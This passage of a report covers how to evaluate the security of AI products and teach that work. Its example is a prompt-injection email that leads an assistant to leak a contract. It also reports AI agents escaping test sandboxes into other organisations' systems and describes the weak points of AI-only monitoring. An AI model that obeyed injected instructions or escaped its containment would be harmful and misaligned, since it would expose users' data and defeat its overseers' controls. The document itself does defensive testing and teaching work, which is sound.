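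The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) would each form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

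The auditors' job is also unclear. Under the accord, they assess whether a company's controls work. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "monitor model safety", which could mean much more or much less. Either way, an auditor who approved a supplier's controls would not have tested whether a stranger's email can make a product built on the supplier's model disclose a contract.

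EU law is binding, but its requirements depend on the product. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing and to protect the models adequately against cyberattack. A voluntary code of practice under the Act adds independent outside evaluators, with exceptions. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act sets requirements for resistance to attacks that include data poisoning and evasion. An ordinary email assistant probably belongs to neither group, and the GDPR, the EU's older data-protection law, is more relevant to it. The GDPR requires organisations that handle personal data to have, where appropriate to the risk, a process for regularly testing their security measures. Organisations can choose the method, so the plan above would be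 one way to comply, but something much less demanding might also be enough.

### Reporting a flaw that several companies share

In the simplest case, testers report a flaw privately to the company that can fix it and agree on a publication date, often about 90 days later. They publish once users have the fix. With AI products, it can be hard to tell which company that is. The fraudster's message worked because the model obeyed it, the permission check allowed any address, and the user clicked "approve". The model's supplier and the assistant's developer could each plausibly say that the other should fix the flaw.

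Testers can narrow this down by running the same attack with a different model in the assistant, and with the same model in a different product. If the attack works in both products but fails with the other model, every product built on the original model may be exposed, and testers should tell its supplier first. The supplier may need months to retrain the model, but a product's developer can tighten a permission in a day. It therefore makes sense to warn developers early too, with only the detail they need to protect their users.

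When many companies' products share a flaw, a neutral coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact the companies and arrange a common date for disclosure. Otherwise, a company that fixes its product early and publicly describes the fix may reveal the attack to people who could use it against the other companies.

Rules for dividing this work are still unsettled. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents at NIST. NIST's announcement of the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work.

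Some reports go to governments. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product. A flaw that only good-faith testers have used doesn't trigger this duty, but the 24-hour deadline could begin if the developer searched its old logs and found that a real fraudster had already used it.

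### Securing the test itself

The testers used an AI agent to write some of their 300 drafts. An agent told to get past defences may also get past the ones meant to contain the test. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. According to Johnson, Google and Meta have also reported escapes, and some of the companies' own researchers think there may have been hundreds or even thousands over the summer.

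In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded with ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The guidance covers incidents from preparation to public reporting. Much of it concerns the sandbox, the closed environment where an agent runs during a test. Companies should give an agent only the access its task requires, use machines that they discard afterwards, and limit network connections to an approved list through a monitored gateway. They should be able to shut an agent down quickly. They should design the sandbox assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit its flaws, as the models in AISI's cyber range did with a badly configured router. After an incident, they should check and strengthen the containment before letting the agent resume.

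Monitoring is a weak point. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reads the guidance as a warning against relying on AI monitors alone. The agencies advise companies to have both people and AI systems attack the controls before using them, and to let AI systems do this only where an agent that exceeded its task couldn't harm critical systems.

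An email assistant is very different from the agents the agencies were mainly considering, but the same measures are easy to apply at this scale. The agent that writes attacks can access only the practice account. The copy of the assistant can send mail only to a server inside the sandbox, and a tester can disconnect both the agent and the copy.

Isolation can also distort the result. If the sandbox blocks all web traffic, an attack that leaks the contract through a web request will fail, and the testers may credit the assistant with a defence it doesn't have. They avoid this by setting up a server inside the sandbox that stands in for the attacker's website. The logs also need to record whether the assistant or the sandbox stopped each failed attack.

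### What the report should contain

The report starts with the decision and the finding behind it. For the email assistant, that could be:

> We recommend against releasing version 4.2 to the customer. Two testers with 160 hours of preparation got confidential information out in 6 of 1,000 runs, including the contract once. The attacks hijacked the model in 30 runs. Users refused to approve 24 of the resulting emails, and no other defence stopped any of them. Pilot logs suggest that many users approve emails without reading them.

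The evaluation report should then give the testers' original plan, any departures from it, and the results at every stage, including failed attacks. It should also include the 300 drafts and 14 ideas as a record of the testers' effort. For each successful attack, the developer needs the logs, the success rate, the severity, a likely cause and a suggested fix. OWASP's severity scale for agents accounts for how much the agent can do unsupervised, whether the effect lasts beyond one session, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can undo it. The exact attack messages should go in a private annex, because customers may see the main report before the fix is ready.

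The list of what the testers did not test is as important as the results. In this case it includes:

- scam messages sent in the user's name, which need no confidential information
- attacks spread over several emails, or hidden in attachments
- a hostile user, a compromised supplier and other people's agents
- theft of the user's login, or a break-in at the mail host
- messages designed to rush or tire the user into approving.

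OWASP wants testers to report such gaps as findings in their own right. It also recommends deciding in advance how thoroughly to test each part, so that any gaps are deliberate and not the result of running out of time. The second gap in the list may be serious because, according to OWASP, a system that resists a single attempt may fail by the tenth turn of a longer exchange.

AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft from a standards body for security software testing, applies only to products that claim to protect agents, and only where the tester can observe and check the agent's chain of actions. It excludes a model's resistance to jailbreaks as a separate property, and data poisoning where no agent acts. A buyer can tell from these stated limits that a product tested under the draft might still contain a poisoned model.

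The best-known general guide is OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025), which covers "trustworthiness" as well as security. Of its 32 test cases, 14 are for the application, seven for the model, six for the infrastructure and five for the data. One case matches the fraudster's attack exactly, and a few others, such as those on leaks of sensitive data and the limits of an agent's behaviour, overlap with it. Still others deal with bias, invented facts or the diversity of training data, which may matter a great deal to the customer but involve no attacker.

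The guide is therefore useful for finding things the plan has missed, such as theft of the model during development. It is less suitable as the outline of a report, because 32 passes could come from one quick attempt at each test. Srivastava's list of evidence to collect for the guide has a similar weakness. It includes prompts, responses, logs, configuration details and recommended fixes, but not the number of failed attempts or the hours spent on them. With that evidence alone, the developer could fully document the stolen contract but could not show a customer how hard it had been to steal.

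## How to teach security evaluation

The testers of the email assistant did not need an advanced attack. They wrote messages in ordinary English, and the harder work was deciding which losses mattered, which attacker to imitate, when to stop and what the results supported. After a course in security evaluation, a student should be able to take an unfamiliar AI product and:

- scope it, by identifying the version, the assets and the parts around the model
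- write a threat model that fits the way people use the product
- test it adaptively, changing the attacks to suit the defences
- measure the result, using a stated counting rule and a judge whose errors they have checked
- report the limits, including what they left untested.

### What students learn from a list of attacks

Many courses go through the attacks one by one. Northeastern University's *CY 4100* (2025), a course on AI security and privacy, covers evasion and poisoning in its third week, membership inference in its fourth, jailbreaks in its fifth, and agents later. Students also present research papers and complete a project that counts for half the grade.

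A course organized by type of attack teaches students why attacks work and how to read the research. Evaluators need both, since someone who has never heard of poisoning won't look for it. But in the week on poisoning, students already know which attack to use, and they can usually assume that the target is vulnerable and that the attacker has the necessary access. An evaluator would have to work these things out. If the attack fails, the students have probably made a mistake in their homework, so they get no practice in ruling out irrelevant attacks or interpreting a failure. A good project can provide that practice, but only if the student chooses to do an evaluation.

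*AI Security Literacy* (2026) describes a similar gap in schools, where the closest existing classroom work teaches pupils to break a model but not to defend or evaluate it.

The wording of an assignment also matters. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and found that their instructions differed in thirteen ways, such as length and how specifically they described the risk. In simulations with AI agents as the testers, changing the instructions changed the results, and the same may well be true of students. An instructor who wants an evaluation rather than an attack could assign "Decide whether a company should trust this assistant with its contracts" instead of "Get the contract out of this assistant."

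### Practising on published research

Students can learn to review evidence by reading *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), which checks 30 papers for ten common pitfalls. The papers come from the four leading security conferences and apply machine learning to security problems, such as detecting malware.

Two reviewers read each paper independently, then discussed it in front of a third who could settle disputes. When in doubt, they favoured the paper. They revised their criteria twice and rechecked their finished reviews each time. Before discussion, their agreement scored 0.832 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

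Each of the 30 papers had at least three of the pitfalls. The most common was sampling bias, where the data doesn't represent the real problem, which affected 90% of papers at least partly. In 73% of papers, the model had learned from information that would not be available in practice. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls they contained. They were not a random sample, but 92% of the 49 authors who answered a survey agreed that lab-only evaluations are frequent in the field.

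"Lab-only evaluation" means testing a system only in a laboratory without discussing its practical limitations. "Inappropriate threat model" means ignoring attacks on the machine learning itself, such as poisoning and evasion. Each pitfall at least partly affected more than half of the papers. Students should notice that the second pitfall involves assuming too weak an attacker, whereas the mistake in the attack on hospital records was assuming too strong an attacker. They should also notice that a laboratory test can be acceptable. The reviewers did not count a pitfall against researchers who had narrowed their claims to allow for it, and a student with no access to a real product can narrow their claims in the same way.

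One experiment by Arp and colleagues would work well in class. They compared Kitsune, a network intrusion detector, with a simple rule. Kitsune extracts 115 features from each packet and feeds them to 13 small neural networks. The rule only counts packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm if the count is unusually high or low. The test data was a recording of a simulated infection by Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected devices. With both detectors set to one false alarm per 1,000 harmless packets, the rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%.

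Students who plot the traffic over time can see why. The attack flooded the network, and all normal activity seemed to stop when it began. This recording was therefore too easy a test to justify a complicated detector. A real infection would probably be a tiny share of the traffic, so the result doesn't show that counting packets would work in practice.

A class could copy the review method, with two students scoring the same paper and a third settling disputes. If the two scorers disagree often, their definitions probably need work.

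### What courses, labs and certificates teach

Several university courses now start from systems. Purdue University's seminar *AI Agentic Security* begins with threat models, then covers access control and sandboxes. Chalmers' *AISec* (2026), a Swedish course mainly for PhD students, lists the ability to "evaluate an AI system in a controlled setting" among its learning outcomes. Columbia University's *LLM Security Course Project Ideas* includes a study of whether secure components stay secure when combined. In University of Lübeck's *Securing Agentic AI*, students extend a benchmark with an attack that crosses layers, such as a message between agents that triggers an unsafe action. Working code and a clear write-up count for more than breadth.

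Students can also learn by attacking small applications. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) has them build programs around language models and then break into a set of vulnerable ones. Reddy's *Words As Weapons* follows each attack with a fix and includes a data theft modelled on EchoLeak. George Washington University trains teachers. Its *Securing AI Systems* shifts the focus from the safety of the model to the safety of the application around it, and has participants mark trust boundaries on a diagram. Its *AI Application Security Lab Design Studio* (2026) supplies a deliberately vulnerable study assistant for practice.

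*Security & Privacy*, a chapter in the open textbook MLSysBook, sets objectives such as classifying threats and designing layers of defence, but none involves running a security test.

In a capture-the-flag contest, players prove that they have broken a target by finding a hidden piece of text, the flag. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) built two such challenges. In the harder one, players poison a bakery's chatbot until it mistakes a popular cookie for another product. According to the instructions, the players built the system and have its training data, so they don't have to write a threat model. They also know there is a flaw to find, because there is a flag. In the first phase of a contest from the University of California, Berkeley, entrants instead build or improve benchmarks for agents (Berkeley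 RDI, *Announcing*).

Professional certificates mostly test either attacking or managing. OffSec's *AI-300* leads to a 24-hour exam in which candidates must compromise a simulated company. Threat modelling is the tenth of eleven modules in its syllabus (OffSec, 2026). Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)* describes a seven-day assessment of a complex AI-driven infrastructure. Candidates must write a professional-standard report to pass. EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional* (2026) covers attacks and also how to build defences.

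CompTIA's *SecAI+*, launched in February 2026, is a one-hour exam of up to 60 questions, with 40% of its content on securing AI systems. ISACA's exam for security managers has 90 questions and is based on 22 job tasks, one of which includes designing and implementing tests of AI products.

Employers and course designers also use the NICE Framework, the US government's catalogue of cybersecurity work and skills. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) added 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements on AI security. It describes AI security as understanding AI systems and using them securely, which is much broader than testing them. In the same update, NIST removed "Skill in developing technical reports" from the catalogue as too broad. A course designer who works only from it could therefore overlook report writing.

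| Course, lab or certificate | What learners mainly do |
| --- | --- |
| Northeastern University | Study attacks on models, and later on agents |
| Purdue University | Study systems and their defences |
| Chalmers, University of Lübeck | Evaluate a system, or build a test for one |
| Columbia University | Depends on the project |
| GWU, *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum*, Reddy | Attack a small system, and sometimes fix it |
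| Kakkad and colleagues | Attack a model through its training data |
| Berkeley RDI | Build evaluations of agents |
| OffSec, EC-Council | Attack a system |
| Hack The Box | Attack a system and write an assessment |
| MLSysBook, CompTIA, ISACA, NIST | Learn to protect or manage systems |

### A proposed sequence of exercises

The following four exercises are a proposal, and no study has tested them as a sequence.

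In one exercise, students reproduce a published attack on a toy model. They train a small spam filter on public emails, repeat the word-changing attack by Biggio and colleagues, and plot the share of spam that gets through against the number of words changed. They also run a check from the Carlini checklist, confirming that an attacker with no limit on changes always succeeds.

In one exercise, students adapt the threat model of a published attack on a spam filter to a real deployment. The published attack assumes the attacker knows every weight in the filter. Students choose a kind of organisation, such as a school, and work out what a spammer could learn about its filter and how many test messages the spammer could send. They rerun the attack on their own filter under those limits, then restore the attacker's advantages one at a time to find out which mattered most.

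One useful exercise is to have students test a small, complete application. Teams of three get an email assistant with invented mail, a filter, a permission check and a confirmation step, all running on machines the university controls. Each team has 20 hours to test two versions and recommend whether a company should use the assistant. The instructor has planted five serious flaws in one version and knows of none in the other, but doesn't tell the teams which is which.

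Teams exchange reports, and each team has five hours to try to overturn the conclusion of the report it receives. A working attack overturns a finding of no serious flaw only if it stays within the report's stated threat model. A team can overturn a finding of a serious flaw by showing, for example, that the attack needs a password the attacker would not have or that the judge counted a harmless email as a leak.

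Instructors also have to decide how much help students may get from AI. Chalmers forbids students to use it for attack ideas or evaluations that they should develop themselves. The *Lab Guide* for CSEC 602 instead encourages students to describe their defence to Claude and ask which attacks it misses. Each rule could suit a different part of this sequence. Students learn more from the toy model if they work out the attack themselves, but a test of the complete application would be unrealistically weak without AI, because a real fraudster can use it. Teams should log their requests to the AI and its responses.

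### Marking a finding of no serious flaw

In its exam report template, OffSec (2026) requires 75 of 100 points to pass, and candidates earn them by breaking into machines. This is reasonable for a test of attacking skill, since the designers made sure the machines have flaws. In a course on evaluation, the same scoring would teach students that a secure system means a low mark and tempt them to exaggerate minor problems.

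The proposed scheme gives no marks for the number of successful attacks.

| Criterion | Marks | What earns full marks if every attack failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | 15 | The report identifies the version, settings and assets |
| Threat model | 20 | The attackers fit the deployment, with reasons for leaving others out |
| Adaptive testing | 25 | The team changed its attacks in response to the defences, and showed that they work with the defences off |
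| Measurement | 20 | The report gives attempts, separate ideas, hours and an upper limit on the success rate |
| Conclusion and limits | 20 | The recommendation is clear and goes no further than the evidence |

A team could still do very little, find nothing and write a tidy report. The planted flaws help expose such a team. Suppose a reader starts by giving a 50% chance that the other version has a serious flaw. A team that found four of the five planted flaws would find such a flaw roughly 80% of the time, so if it finds nothing, the formula already used for attacks that nobody has seen in use lowers the chance to 17%. If a team that found only one planted flaw finds nothing, the chance is still 44%. These figures are rough, because five flaws are a small sample and the instructor may have planted easy ones, but a marker can use them to justify trusting one clean result more than another.

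A team whose conclusion is overturned should lose marks only for the weakness that caused the error. If a team could lose its whole grade to one lucky attack, students would write reports too cautious for any company to use. A report that makes no recommendation is also useless to a company, so it should score badly on its conclusion.

### Does this teaching work?

Few studies have examined teaching of this kind, and those described here did not measure whether students became better at evaluating a whole system.

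*An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes an activity taught to 22 students at the University of Washington Tacoma. Students inspected three downloadable skills for an AI agent and recommended approving, changing or rejecting each one. They then ran a scanner that searches a skill's files for risky settings and instructions, and reconsidered their recommendations. The activity is closer to a documentation audit than to a security test, because nobody attacked a running agent, but it requires students to judge whether a skill should be approved, which a typical attack exercise does not.

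The scripts in all three skills were harmless, and the danger was in the written instructions and settings. One skill, for example, let the agent act without asking the user. Students who found nothing wrong in the script tended to conclude that the whole skill was safe. Afterwards, six of the 11 survey respondents said more specifically that a reviewer has to check the agent's behaviour as well as the code. Their average confidence that they could apply an audit procedure rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 5.

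Wen and colleagues did not collect the students' worksheets as research data, so they can't tell whether the recommendations improved. They also had no comparison group. All three skills contained a risk, so students never practised approving a safe one. Adding a harmless skill would be an easy improvement.

Kakkad and colleagues tested their two capture-the-flag challenges on 15 students, nearly all of whom had played capture-the-flag before. Afterwards, more of the students saw a connection between machine learning and security, but the study measured their opinions, not their skill. In a separate survey of 12 professionals, none mentioned such contests as a way of keeping up with attacks on AI.

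Students' stated opinions can be a poor guide to their behaviour. *Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that 61 undergraduates often accepted insecure code written by AI, even though they had taken security courses and said they were sceptical of AI-written code. Students who say they would question a clean test result may likewise accept one when a deadline is near.

A better study would randomly assign students to a course on attacks or a course on evaluation, then have both groups assess the same unfamiliar application. Markers who don't know which course a student took would judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion. If 60% of one group and 80% of the other reached a well-supported conclusion, the number of students needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference would be about

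(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.2² ≈ 78.

That makes about 156 students, seven times as many as Wen and colleagues taught, so several universities would probably have to run the study together.

### Should students attack live products?

An instructor who requires an attack on a commercial chatbot passes much of the legal risk to students, who may not understand it and cannot easily refuse an assignment that affects their grade. A student who attacks a live product without permission could break the law, and a mistake could expose a stranger's data. A classroom copy is less realistic, though, and students who never see a live product may underestimate how untidy real systems are.

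The *Lab Guide* allows attacks only on systems that students built in the course, and anyone who breaks the rule fails. Chalmers requires students to follow its rules for using IT resources. Arp and colleagues accept that simulation is sometimes the only ethical option. A report on a simulated system can avoid the lab-only pitfall by stating what the simulation leaves out.

Even a classroom application can involve an outside company if it sends its prompts to a commercial model. Running an open-weight model on the university's own computers avoids this. Instructors who want more realism could ask a company for written permission to test a copy of its product with invented data. Bug bounties can suit experienced students, but they should be voluntary and ungraded, since a student might search for weeks and find nothing.

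Students may still find a real flaw by accident, for example when their attack on the classroom assistant also works on the commercial email account they use at home. The course should tell them in advance to stop, keep a record and contact the instructor, who can report the flaw to the company on the university's behalf.
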